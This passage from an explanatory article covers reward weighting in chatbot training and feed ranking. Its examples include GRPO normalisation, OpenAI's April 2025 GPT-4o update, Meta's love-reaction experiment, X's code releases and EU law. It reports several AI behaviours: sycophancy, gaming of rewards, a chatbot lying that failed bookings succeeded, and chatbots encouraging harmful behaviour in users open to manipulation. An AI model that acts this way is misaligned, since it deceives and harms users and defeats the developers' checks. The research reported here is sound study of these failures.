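The preferences recorded in Chatbot Arena and HH-RLHF are therefore nearly opposite on refusals, and developers often mix such datasets. Movva and colleagues found that Arena voters tended to choose unsafe answers over correct refusals. They reversed the labels on the 1,000 pairs where this was clearest and trained a reward model on the result. Its accuracy on a safety test was 46.2%, compared with 8.9% for a model trained on the original votes, and its other abilities hardly changed. Researchers using a hand-written list of features might not have found those pairs. Their method also found more than 1.5 times as many statistically significant preferences as *Inverse Constitutional AI*.

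In Community Alignment, the most divisive feature was whether an answer used paragraphs or bullet points. Most people preferred bullet points, but an estimated 18% preferred paragraphs. A single reward model would give bullet points a positive weight for everyone.

The method can't find a preference for something that never differs between the two answers in a pair. If both answers in every pair are equally polite, the data can't show whether people prefer politeness, although a reward model may still respond to it. Because of the filtering, the method also reveals little about correctness. A short description rarely captures everything that activates a feature, so Movva and colleagues advise reading the underlying examples before acting on one.

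Developers can instead build a reward model with readable weights from the start. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) lists a weight of +0.00036 for a feature described as guidance and support. As with the weights in a feed, the number means little unless we know how much the feature varies. In *From Constitutions to Control* (2026), Gaebler, Isley and colleagues wrote 329 criteria based on the principles Anthropic publishes for its chatbot, then fitted weights for 89 of them using rankings made by language models. They found that the fitted weights encouraged sycophancy, so they changed the weights to penalise it and trained models that were much less swayed by users' opinions. Because the rankings didn't come from people, these weights don't show what human raters want.

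### Predicting a choice and causing a score

In Community Alignment, answers that emphasised environmental sustainability were 34 percentage points less likely to win. The raters were probably rejecting these answers because they were off-topic, rather than because they disliked the subject. Movva and colleagues read the examples and found that sustainability was mostly irrelevant to the questions, and three quarters of the raters described themselves as politically centrist or left-leaning.

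Sustainability therefore predicted their choices without necessarily being the reason for them. A reward model trained on those choices could still learn to penalise it, even when a user asks how to heat a house sustainably. A regression on the choices can reveal this risk, but only a test of the reward model can show whether it has learned the penalty.

Fein and colleagues' results for Skywork-Llama-8B show how far a correlation and a controlled test can differ. Across a broad set of questions and answers, the model's scores had a correlation of +0.27 with length, which suggests that it rewards length. Yet it is one of the newer models that gave wordier answers lower scores in the maths test, which held correctness constant. Longer answers in the broad set may have scored higher because they were better. The model may also treat length differently in maths, so the controlled test doesn't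 settle how it would score a long essay.

Even a clean test of a reward model on existing answers doesn't show what a language model trained on its scores will learn to write. Lamparth and colleagues trained a small language model using Skywork-Llama-8B's scores, with and without a penalty on length. Without the penalty, the model's confidence and accuracy stayed at their original levels. With it, the model's answers became shorter, as intended, but it became overconfident and got fewer open-ended factual questions right, though its accuracy on multiple-choice questions didn't change. They attribute this to the penalty shifting pressure from length to another feature that the reward model favoured.

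The experiment used one small language model and one reward model, so it doesn't show how common the problem is. Lamparth and colleagues also prove, more generally, that scores on a fixed set of answers can look identical whether a correction has removed a bias, moved it to another feature or made the answers worse. None of the 30 published corrections they reviewed came with enough evidence to tell these cases apart. They recommend applying a corrected reward model to at least two language models, then measuring the length, confidence, sycophancy and correctness of the answers it selects or trains them to write.

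## Adding several reward signals together

Lamparth and colleagues trained their language model on two reward signals at once when they added a length penalty to a reward model's scores. Chatbot companies use more than two. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists what the company's signals are meant to measure: whether a response is correct, helpful and safe, whether it follows the company's written rules for its models, and whether users like it.

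The simplest way to combine reward signals is a weighted sum, as in a feed. A single reward model can also do this by rating an answer separately for, say, correctness and wordiness, then adding up the weighted ratings. As in a feed, the stated weights don't show how much each signal counts, and a common training method also changes the balance between them.

### How normalisation changes the weights

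Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) is a widely used form of reinforcement learning for language models. For each question, the model writes a group of answers, for example 4 or 16, and the software scores them all. It then calculates each answer's "advantage":

advantage = (the answer's total reward − the group's average) ÷ the group's standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. With a single reward, the division makes the scale irrelevant, so marks out of 100 work as well as marks out of 1. With several rewards, developers usually add them up before normalising the total, so the rewards' relative scales still matter.

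Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues (2025), in *MO-GRPO*, worked out how strongly each reward correlates with the advantage. For uncorrelated rewards and a large group, the result is:

correlation with the advantage = the reward's standard deviation ÷ the total's standard deviation

Suppose a developer adds a correctness reward and a readability reward, each with a weight of 1. The two are uncorrelated, and their standard deviations are 0.5 and 0.05. The total then has a standard deviation of about 0.502, and its correlation is 0.995 with correctness and 0.0995 with readability. Correctness has ten times the influence of readability, although nobody chose that ratio. If the rewards are correlated, each one's correlation with the total also depends on its correlation with the other.

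Four invented answers show the same ratio:

| Answer | Correctness | Readability | Advantage in GRPO | Advantage if each reward is normalised first |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right and easy to read | 1 | 0.8 | 1.09 | 2 |
| Right and hard to read | 1 | 0.7 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Wrong and easy to read | 0 | 0.8 | −0.90 | 0 |
| Wrong and hard to read | 0 | 0.7 | −1.09 | −2 |

In GRPO, being right raises an answer's advantage by 1.99 and being easy to read raises it by 0.20. Ichihara and colleagues propose normalising each reward separately and then adding the results, as shown in the last column. This gives both rewards the same influence, which may not be what the developer wants either. A right answer that is hard to read now has the same advantage as a wrong one that is easy to read. A developer who cares more about correctness still has to give it a larger weight after normalising.

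The balance also changes from question to question, because the standard deviation is calculated separately for each question's group of answers. If every answer to an easy question is right, they all get the same correctness reward, and only readability determines the advantages. In GRPO, halving the weight on readability would not change the advantages for this group, because it would also halve the standard deviation they are divided by.

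Ichihara and colleagues tested the remedy by training three small language models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. One reward measured the translation's accuracy and the other its readability. As a separate check, they had GPT-4o-mini compare the new translations with the original model's.

| Model and training | Accuracy score | Readability score | Preferred to the original model |
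|---|---|---|---|
| Sarashina, GRPO | 0.62 | 0.86 | 66.0% |
| Sarashina, MO-GRPO | 0.69 | 0.76 | 76.8% |
| Qwen, GRPO | 0.65 | 0.74 | 53.0% |
| Qwen, MO-GRPO | 0.67 | 0.67 | 88.8% |
| Llama, GRPO | 0.60 | 0.90 | 35.6% |
| Llama, MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

The readability score penalised difficult Japanese words, and Llama trained with GRPO eventually stopped using Japanese characters at all. In one example, it rewrote the English sentence in simpler English and scored 0.99 for readability.

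The results for Qwen are harder to interpret because MO-GRPO hardly changed either score from the original 0.67 and 0.66, yet the judge preferred the new translations 88.8% of the time. The judge was probably responding to something that neither reward measured.

In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) propose nearly the same remedy for a different fault. Suppose the model writes two answers and there are two pass-or-fail rewards. If one answer fails both and the other passes one, GRPO gives them advantages of −0.71 and 0.71. The advantages are the same if the other answer passes both, so passing the second test adds nothing to its advantage. GDPO normalises each reward separately, which widens the advantages in the second case to −1.41 and 1.41. It then normalises the totals across many questions to keep training stable.

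In a test of how well a small model used software tools, the model averaged 32.8% accuracy with GDPO and 30.2% with GRPO. It followed the required format 80.7% of the time with GDPO and 76.3% with GRPO. Liu and colleagues claim that GDPO consistently does better, but their results include a few small exceptions. On one set of maths problems, for example, a larger model scored 93.9% with GDPO and 94.1% with GRPO. Other researchers have since adopted GDPO, including for image prompts in *APE* (2026) and for search in *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026).

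### When changing a weight isn't enough

Liu and colleagues also trained models to solve maths problems briefly. An answer earned one point for being right and one for staying within 4,000 tokens. With equal weights, a short wrong answer was therefore worth as much as a long right one:

| Answer | Plain sum | Sum with a gate |
|---|---|---|
| Right and short | 2 | 2 |
| Right and long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong and short | 1 | 0 |
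| Wrong and long | 0 | 0 |

Writing less is easier than solving harder problems. One model reached nearly the full score for length within the first 100 of 500 training steps, while its accuracy fell.

Liu and colleagues tried the obvious solution, lowering the weight on length, with the model DeepSeek-R1-7B. Cutting the weight from 1 to 0.75 or 0.5 had little effect on how many answers exceeded the limit. The share of long answers on AIME, a difficult maths competition, clearly rose only at 0.25.

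A gate worked better. It gives the point for length only if the answer is also right, so brevity can't make up for a mistake. These are the results on AIME, with equal weights:

| Training | Right answers | Answers over the limit |
|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 85.6% |
| GRPO, plain sum | 50.2% | 2.1% |
| GDPO, plain sum | 53.1% | 0.2% |
| GRPO, gate | 53.3% | 29.2% |
| GDPO, gate | 57.7% | 12.3% |

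Only GDPO with the gate made the model more accurate than it was before training. The gate also led to more long answers, presumably because wrong answers no longer received extra reward for being short. With the gate, lowering the weight on length steadily increased the share of long answers, so the weight could now be used to control length.

### Rubrics and their weights

A rubric is a checklist for marking an answer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used rubrics to train a model on medical and scientific questions, many of which have no single answer that software can check. Language models used a reference answer to write 7 to 20 checklist items for each question, and labelled each item essential, important, optional or a pitfall to avoid.

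The researchers compared two ways of turning a rubric into a reward. In the explicit version, a judge model decides whether the answer meets each item, and a formula does the rest:

reward = total weight of the items met ÷ total weight of all items

Essential items had a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3 and avoided pitfalls 0.9. One question asks how much sodium bicarbonate a man with severe acidosis should receive in the first four hours. Its rubric has two essential items, three important ones, one optional one and one pitfall, for a total weight of 5.3. An answer that met every item except stating the recommended dose would score 0.81, although the question asks for the dose. An answer that gave the dose but missed two important items and the optional one would score 0.68. A gate on the dose would prevent the first answer from outscoring the second.

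In the implicit version, the judge sees the whole labelled rubric and gives the answer a single mark from 1 to 10. It can mark an answer down heavily for leaving out the dose, but nobody can tell how much each item counted. This version did best overall. Gunjal and colleagues conclude that fixed weights are easier to interpret but can be brittle and hard to tune.

In the paper, the implicit version beat a judge that had no rubric by up to 31% on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and 7% on a set of science questions. These gains don't measure the difference between implicit and explicit weights. GPT-4o-mini was the judge in both training and the HealthBench evaluation, so some of the medical gain may come from learning to score well with that judge.

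The choice of items seems to have mattered more than their weights. In a separate test on HealthBench, a model trained with the full rubrics scored 37.2%, and one trained without the importance labels scored 38.8%. Using only the essential items lowered the score to 34.9%. This resembles Dawes's finding that crude weights often work well when the sum includes the right measurements.

Rubrics can also supplement automatic checks. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of research on rubrics, cites a study in which training on both worked better than training on either alone.

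### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered people, and OpenAI later acknowledged that the update had also validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions. Late on Sunday 27 April, the company tried to limit the damage by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version, and the rollback took about a day.

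The update added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. It also included fresher data and changes to memory, among other things. In an early assessment, OpenAI said that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together they had "weakened the influence of our primary reward signal", which had been holding sycophancy in check. OpenAI did not publish the weights or describe the primary signal.

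A developer can weaken a signal without lowering its weight by adding another signal that favours different answers. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the primary signal has a weight of 1 and scores a frank answer 0.3 higher than a flattering one, while the thumbs signal scores the flattering one 0.5 higher. If the thumbs signal has a weight above 0.6, the flattering answer gets the higher total.

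| Frank answer's lead on the primary signal | Weight on thumbs | Frank answer's lead in the total |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0 | 0.30 |
| 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.05 |
| 0.3 | 0.7 | −0.05 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | −0.05 |

Adding the thumbs signal at a weight of 0.5 leaves the frank answer slightly ahead. A somewhat higher weight reverses the order, as does any other change that makes the primary signal less sensitive to flattery. Several changes could therefore cause a problem together that none would cause alone.

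Outsiders can't tell how much the thumbs ratings contributed. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback". The same statement describes thumbs ratings as a normal part of training, so it isn't clear what was new about the signal added in April. A New York Times investigation, *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), is more definite, reporting that OpenAI's teams found they had given too much weight to conversations users liked.

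Before OpenAI released the update, some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off. But the automated tests looked good, and the small number of users in the A/B tests seemed to like the update. The company had no test for sycophancy in its launch process. It released the update because of the positive results from users and later called this the wrong decision.

The two accounts differ on how clear the warning was. OpenAI says its testers didn't explicitly flag sycophancy. According to three employees interviewed by Hill and Valentino-DeVries, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy.

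Return visits also influenced the choice. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by April 2025, the share of people who came back daily or weekly had become an important measure at OpenAI. The company made many candidate versions and tested a handful on users. According to four employees, the version that became the April update, known internally as HH, stood out because users preferred its answers and were more likely to return to it daily.

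Neither account says that return visits were part of the reward during training. But choosing a version by its A/B results is also a form of optimisation. If some candidates flatter more than others, and people are more likely to return to a chatbot that flatters them, a company can end up with a flattering model even if its reward signals are neutral. At OpenAI, user approval probably counted both in the reward and in the choice between versions.

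The rollback didn't remove all the sycophancy. OpenAI replaced HH with GG, a version from March, but GG was one of the last couple of updates that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had said were too sycophantic. Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. HH was available for only a few days, so it can't explain a problem that continued through the spring and summer, and the reporters don't link individual cases to particular reward weights.

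OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let problems with a model's behaviour block a launch even when A/B tests look good. It also planned to let volunteers try some versions before release. In August 2025, it made the less validating GPT-5 the default. By October, the head of ChatGPT had told staff that the safer version wasn't connecting with users, and an internal memo set a goal of raising daily active users by 5% by year's end. OpenAI's spokeswoman said the company pays attention to whether people return because returning shows that ChatGPT is useful.

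### Varying one weight at Meta

Meta ran a more informative experiment on a similar signal, described in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*. The company trained three versions of its chatbot that differed only in the weight on predicted love reactions, keeping the weights on helpfulness and safety at 0.7 and 0.3.

| Weight on love | Love reactions from users | Helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
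|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

The chatbot became more cheerful, and love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat. Only about one message in 1,000 gets a love reaction, so a 28% rise means about 28 more per 100,000 messages. Meta calculated the statistical uncertainty as if every message were independent, although one person can send many. The smaller gain (p = 0.034) is therefore less certain than it looks.

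The chatbot also learned to end conversations. Users often give a love reaction as they finish a chat, and in the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to receive one. With a weight of 0.3, the chatbot sometimes said goodbye repeatedly, even in reply to gibberish. Meta saw no such repetition at 0.1, but the use of "bye" still rose well over half as much as it did at 0.3. Both versions trained on love reactions also asked about half as many follow-up questions.

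In the paper's results, helpfulness fell by 16% and safety also got worse, although its introduction says that the 28% gain came "while maintaining helpfulness and safety". The reward model for love was poor at telling factual answers from false ones, and it sometimes penalised appropriate refusals, so Meta relied on the other two signals to correct it.

Those signals may have had little chance to do so. Meta applied each reward model to its own set of prompts instead of adding up three scores for the same answer. When the chatbot said goodbye too early on a prompt from the love set, the helpfulness model apparently didn't score that reply. The researchers suggest adding a gate in future, so that a reply earns the love reward only if it also scores well on helpfulness.

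### Training on users who can be manipulated

Meta's results are averages over all users, and an average can hide serious harm to a few. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) studied this risk with simulated users. One language model acted as the chatbot, and another supplied the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings that real users would give. The researchers trained the chatbot on the best- and worst-rated conversations, collected new ones and repeated the process.

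In one setting, users asked the chatbot to book something, but its booking tool failed. Users couldn't see the failure and tended to give bad ratings when the chatbot admitted it. After training, the chatbot often claimed that the booking had worked.

In another, users talked about personal problems such as drug use. Most gave good ratings to sensible advice, but a minority preferred encouragement to do what they already wanted. Even when this minority was only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognise them from details of their background and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while still giving everyone else appropriate advice.

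Williams and colleagues tried two remedies. Mixing in standard safety data didn't help much, even when it made up 75% of the training data. Having another model filter out harmful conversations often worked better, but it could make the problem harder to detect. In the booking setting, for example, the chatbot stopped lying about the failure and instead tried to talk users out of booking.

These experiments show that such targeting can emerge, but not how often it would happen with real people. The researchers chose situations where they expected harm, and they gave the simulated minority traits such as gullibility or dependence on the chatbot. The effect persisted, though, when they didn't state those traits directly. Unlike Meta's, the chatbot also had no separate rewards for helpfulness or safety.

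Public tests for sycophancy and toxicity often failed to detect the change. When only 2% of users were open to manipulation, the chatbot scored no differently than before training. Williams and colleagues recommend examining the model's answers in the kinds of conversations it was trained on, which normally only the developer can do.

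## How outsiders find out the weights

Employees can look up the weights their company uses, but outsiders have to read whatever code the company publishes, compare the feeds that different rules produce, or rely on laws that make the company explain its ranking. X is the best example of how much each method can reveal, because it has published an unusual amount of its feed code and outside researchers have repeatedly run experiments on it.

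### X's code releases, 2023 to 2026

These were the main releases of code for the For You feed:

| Release | What X disclosed | What it withheld |
|---|---|---|
| March 2023 | Much of the ranking code and, separately, the weights | Trained models and their data |
| January 2026 | Code for a new ranking system based on Grok | Weights, trained model and training data |
| May 2026 | More code, with the names of the weights | Values of the weights, training code |
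| August 2026 | Weights, filters and model configuration | Systems that predict whether a post breaks the rules |

NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics called the 2023 code highly redacted and incomplete, but saw nothing to suggest that the published parts weren't authentic. A critic quoted by Fortune (2023) dismissed the release as "a political declaration in the form of a GitHub repo". (GitHub is a site where programmers share code.)

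The ranking system that X described in January 2026 predicts reactions with a model based on Grok, the language model from Elon Musk's AI company. X promised an update every four weeks, according to the trade site PPC Land. Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say* (2026) reports that X left out the weights this time "for security reasons". John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, told Engadget that such releases create a pretence of transparency, because nobody can use them for an audit. Ruggero Lazzaroni, who simulates social networks at the University of Graz, said he couldn't reproduce X's feed because he had the code but not the model it runs.

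The 2023 formula also multiplied predictions, so Lazzaroni was mistaken in saying that it scored posts by their actual likes and shares and that only the new version predicts them. But X has removed the hand-engineered features, so outsiders can now learn less from the code about why the model predicts a particular reaction.

Gregor Wiedemann, a researcher at the Leibniz Institute for Media Research in Hamburg, was worried about political bias. In Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X's Algorithm Published*, he said that earlier versions had openly shown a preference for Musk's posts, whereas any bias in the new system would be hidden in the trained model. If the model has learned that anger attracts reactions, it could be politically biased without anyone writing a preference into the code. This is plausible, but outsiders can't check it from the published code without the model.

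X says in its notes that the May release includes a "runnable end-to-end inference pipeline", meaning software that produces predictions from start to finish. The developer Roberg (2026) reported in *xAI open-sourced their ranker. It doesn't compile*, an article written with an AI model, that the code refers to more than 60 settings in a file X had left out. Roberg also found a syntax error in one Python file, where somebody had apparently deleted half a condition. The two claims don't necessarily conflict, because the runnable pipeline may be a separate part of the release.

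The names of the settings remained. One of them, NEW_USER_OON_WEIGHT_FACTOR, apparently adjusts how often new users see posts from accounts they don't follow. Roberg argues that such names reveal what the company considers worth adjusting. But a name doesn't show how large a weight is, or even whether it is zero. The weight on profile visits, for example, turned out to be zero in August.

The release of 13 August was much more useful. According to X, it made the published code 10 to 15 times larger and included the weights in use. In *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times more than a like"), Antipov (2026) called it far more substantial than the earlier releases and pointed out bonuses for new authors. Keith Coleman, X's vice president of product, told TechCrunch that people could run the ranker themselves, as quoted in Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its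 Ranking and Filtering Algorithms*.

### Is this the code X runs?

Published code shows only what a company says it runs. Musk seemed to recognise this on 15 July 2026, when he promised to release all of X's code after a security review and said he would invite outside reviewers to check that the live system matched it (TechNews, *馬斯克：X 全面開源，貼文推薦演算法完全公開*, 2026).

X kept only part of this promise in its August release. It withheld some systems. Business Standard reports that X let outside specialists in recommender systems review the code in advance, but neither that report nor the TechCrunch interview mentions a check against the live feed.

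To make that check, a reviewer would need records of real requests to the feed, including the candidate posts, the user's history and the order X showed. The reviewer could then run the published code on the same inputs and see whether it produced the same order. Only X can supply these records. X would also have to allow repeated checks, ideally at times it didn't choose, because it could change a weight after any single check.

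X lets some users check a smaller part of the system. A page called Under the Hood lists the labels X has applied to an account and its posts, some of which can limit their reach. X initially offered it to a random selection of accounts that were at least a year old and had posted at least 10 times in the previous month. Users who suspect that X is hiding their posts can look for a label there, then look up what it does in the published code. But the list also comes from X, so users still have to trust that it is complete.

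### Reading the code after the Southport riots

Researchers can learn something from a formula even without the trained model. On 29 July 2024, a 17-year-old murdered three girls in Southport, England. False claims that he was a Muslim asylum seeker spread on X and elsewhere, and racist riots followed in several towns. A year later, Amnesty International's *UK: Technical Explainer on X's Recommender System* (2025) used the 2023 code to argue that X's design had helped the claims spread.

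Amnesty International found no sign that X's ranking model assesses whether a post is false or harmful before boosting it, although separate filters remove some posts that break the platform's rules. Anyone can verify from the published formula that a false post that starts an argument can score as well as a true one that starts a friendly discussion, unless the model also expects negative reactions.

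The formula penalised predicted reports, so the penalty could apply to a post from the start. The explainer is therefore less convincing when it claims that the penalty depends on users reporting a post and so typically takes effect only after the post has gone viral. X hasn't published the model's predictions, so outsiders can't tell whether the penalty applied from the start to the Southport claims.

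Amnesty also examined 292 posts and reposts from the account of Tommy Robinson, a far-right activist with about 900,000 followers. Within days, 15% had more than a million views, which suggests that many reached people who didn't follow him. Amnesty acknowledges that users' resharing and heavy activity during a crisis could also have raised the numbers. A view count doesn't show how people came across a post, and one person can view the same post several times.

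The published weights may also have been out of date by the time of the riots, because X had released them more than a year earlier and its staff change them often. Amnesty put its allegations about the lack of safeguards to X in July 2025 and got no reply. The code is good evidence that X had built a system capable of promoting such posts, but it can't show how much of their spread the weights caused.

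### Comparing feeds

Experiments on feeds avoid some of these problems because they observe what the live system does. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) studied 806 American Twitter users recruited in February 2023, a few weeks before the first code release. A browser extension recorded the first ten tweets that Twitter's algorithm would have shown each person. The researchers also collected the ten newest tweets from accounts that person followed. They mixed the two sets and asked participants about each tweet, including whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

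The differences below are in standard deviations, so questions with different answer scales can be compared. Positive numbers mean the algorithm's tweets scored higher than the newest tweets.

| Participants' judgement | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Author expresses anger | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Reader feels angry | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Tweet is partisan | – | +0.24 |
| Author is hostile to the other political side | – | +0.24 |
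| Reader feels better about the other side | – | −0.17 |
| Reader wants to see tweets like this | +0.06 | −0.18 |

If expressed anger followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean the algorithm's average tweet was angrier than about 68% of the newest tweets. The last row is more relevant to weights. People slightly preferred the algorithm's choices overall, but liked its political choices less than the newest political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the platform with the algorithm than with a chronological feed. So for political tweets, the reactions Twitter optimised for were a poor proxy for what people said they wanted.

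The researchers also re-ranked the roughly 20 tweets they had for each person by that person's own answers, and kept the top ten. These were less angry and less partisan than Twitter's selection, almost entirely because the re-ranking removed tweets from the other political side and tweets hostile to the reader's own side. Hostility towards the other side stayed about the same. When the researchers broke ties in favour of less hostile tweets, hostility fell without this loss of tweets from the other side. The pool was small and half of it came from Twitter's algorithm, so a platform choosing from thousands of tweets might get different results.

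The participants were also younger and more likely to be Democrats than Twitter users in a national survey, and they rated tweets one at a time instead of scrolling through a feed. Milli and colleagues measured immediate reactions, so the study can't show whether people's opinions changed in the long run.

### Seven weeks with the algorithm on or off

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026), a larger experiment published in Nature, tested whether the feed changes opinions. The researchers randomly assigned active American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for about seven weeks in the summer of 2023, and 4,965 people completed the final survey. About three quarters had used the algorithmic feed before the experiment, so the researchers could study the effects of switching it both on and off.

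Switching it on made a difference. These are the raw results for about 1,200 people who had previously used the chronological feed:

| Outcome | Stayed on chronological | Switched to algorithmic |
|---|---|---|
| Used X at least as much as before | 76.8% | 82.1% |
| Called the investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% |
| Held a negative view of Ukraine's president | 33.4% | 40.9% |
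| Followed a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% |

A combined measure of political attitudes moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Party loyalty and hostility between parties didn't change measurably. Switching the algorithm off had no significant effect on political attitudes.

Gauthier and colleagues explain the difference partly by whom people follow. Those who switched to the algorithmic feed began to follow more conservative activists, whose posts would still appear after a switch back to the chronological feed. This could also explain why an earlier study found no effect on attitudes from switching off the algorithm on Facebook and Instagram. But the people who had originally chosen the chronological feed may differ in other ways, such as wanting more control. The researchers adjusted for age, education and similar traits,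 but acknowledge that they couldn't rule out differences they hadn't measured.

To find out what the algorithm promoted, the researchers used a browser extension to record the first 100 posts in both versions of some participants' feeds:

| Type of post | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| Conservative | 14.6% | 17.1% |
| Liberal | 32.0% | 33.0% |
| From political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% |
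| From news outlets | 26.7% | 11.3% |
| From entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% |

After accounting for differences between users, the researchers found that the share of conservative posts rose by about a fifth. The share of liberal posts rose by about 3%. The fall in news was much larger than either increase. These figures describe X in 2023, and it has since replaced the ranking model, so they may not apply to its current feed.

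### Feeds and personal values

The Stanford-led study *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether X's feed reflects what people consider important in life. The researchers surveyed 715 X users about 19 basic values, from humility to hedonism, and compared the posts in each person's For You feed with those in their Following feed, which shows only posts from accounts they have chosen. The For You feed was more likely to amplify posts that conflicted with a user's values than posts that matched them.

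Stanford HAI's summary, *Your 'For You' Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), attributes the result to users' tendency to engage more with content they disagree with. It gives no effect sizes, so it doesn't show whether the mismatch is large enough for a user to notice. The result could be consistent with the finding that people slightly preferred the algorithm's tweets overall, though the two seem to conflict, because someone who values modesty may still enjoy a funny, boastful post.

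*Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) let people choose which values their feed should favour, then ranked posts by how strongly a language model judged them to express those values. The resulting order was uncorrelated with X's. X's order may still have been useful to those people, because they may also want posts that are new, funny or from friends, and ranking only by values doesn't account for those preferences.

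Stanford researchers built a browser extension that re-ranks a feed by the values its user selects. They acknowledge that it could end up showing people little beyond what they already like.

### Why a feed doesn't reveal its weights

None of these experiments measured a weight, and even a perfect record of someone's feed would fit many different sets of weights. The invented posts below use only likes and replies. X weighted a reply 27 times as heavily as a like in 2023, and 10 times as heavily in August 2026.

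| Post | Chance of a like | Chance of a reply | Score with the 2023 weights | Score with the 2026 weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.104 | 0.070 |
| B | 0.04 | 0.012 | 0.182 | 0.080 |
| C | 0.04 | 0.008 | 0.128 | 0.060 |

B ranks first with either set of weights. An outsider who sees B above A learns only that a reply has more than 7.5 times the weight of a like, because at 7.5 the two posts would tie. The order of A and C is more informative. If A ranks above C, a reply has less than 15 times the weight of a like, which rules out the 2023 weights. With enough pairs like these, an outsider could estimate the ratio of the two weights quite accurately.

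But this works only if the outsider knows the predictions, and normally only the platform does. Suppose X's model halved its predicted chance of a reply for every post, and X doubled the weight on replies. Every score would stay the same, so nobody could detect the change by observing the feed. Actual counts of likes and replies are a poor substitute for predictions, because the model makes a separate prediction for each viewer, and a post that ranks higher collects more reactions.

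A researcher who can run X's ranker could give it a consenting user's history and some posts, and get its predictions directly. These would match the predictions X uses only if the published model is the one X runs and the researcher has all the inputs it receives.

Steps before and after scoring also decide much of what a feed shows. If a post is missing, the system may never have retrieved it, a filter may have removed it, or the final pass for variety may have pushed it down. On X, for example, the share of news posts fell from 26.7% in the chronological feed to 11.3% in the algorithmic feed. The chronological feed contained only accounts the user followed, while the algorithmic feed added others. If half of the algorithmic feed came from accounts the user didn't follow, and none of those were news outlets, the share of news would fall to about 13.4% even if X picked the other half at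 random from followed accounts. Much of the fall could therefore come from how X finds candidate posts, but it could equally come from low predicted reactions to news or from a rule that demotes links.

Researchers can rule out one of these explanations by comparing only posts from accounts that people already follow. *Crowdsourced audit of Twitter's recommender systems* did this with volunteers. For 51 far-left participants, the algorithm amplified tweets by far-left accounts they followed by 21.8%, with a 95% interval from 5.0% to 42.6%. Amplification of tweets by right-leaning accounts was −11.2%, but the interval ran from −32.8% to +12.4%, so the true effect could be zero. This method shows more clearly how Twitter ordered posts, but it can't separate the effect of the weights from the effect of the predictions they multiply.

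The most direct test is to change one weight and nothing else, as Meta did with love reactions to its chatbot. Only the platform can do that, but outsiders can use a browser extension to re-rank posts after the platform has chosen them. Milli and colleagues cite an experiment of this kind in which moving politically hostile posts down on X didn't reduce how often people liked and shared posts. Such experiments show what a different ranking rule would do, which may matter more to a designer than the exact current weights.

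### What European law requires

Article 27 of the European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires online platforms to describe the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, in plain language. Platforms must name the criteria that matter most in deciding what people see, give the reasons for the parameters' relative importance, and tell users about any options for changing the parameters.

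The article doesn't require numbers. A platform could say that it gives replies more importance than likes to encourage conversation, without saying whether that means twice the weight or 27 times. Readers couldn't calculate a score or an effective weight from such a statement, but regulators could compare this public claim with internal documents.

Article 5 of the EU's platform-to-business regulation, which took effect in 2020, is similar but protects businesses that sell through platforms. Marketplaces and similar services must tell these businesses the main parameters that determine ranking and the reasons for their relative importance. Search engines have a comparable duty. Companies don't have to disclose their algorithms, or information that would, with reasonable certainty, let people manipulate search results in ways that deceive or harm consumers. In November 2025, the European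 Commission proposed repealing the regulation as part of a wider simplification of digital laws.

The DSA sets stricter rules for platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, including X. They must offer at least one version of each recommender system that doesn't use profiling, which gives researchers a baseline. Independent auditors must check each year whether the platforms comply, and regulators can require the platforms to explain the design, logic and testing of their algorithms. Under Article 40, researchers approved by regulators can request internal data to study risks to society, such as effects on elections. The detailed rules for these requests took effect in October 2025.

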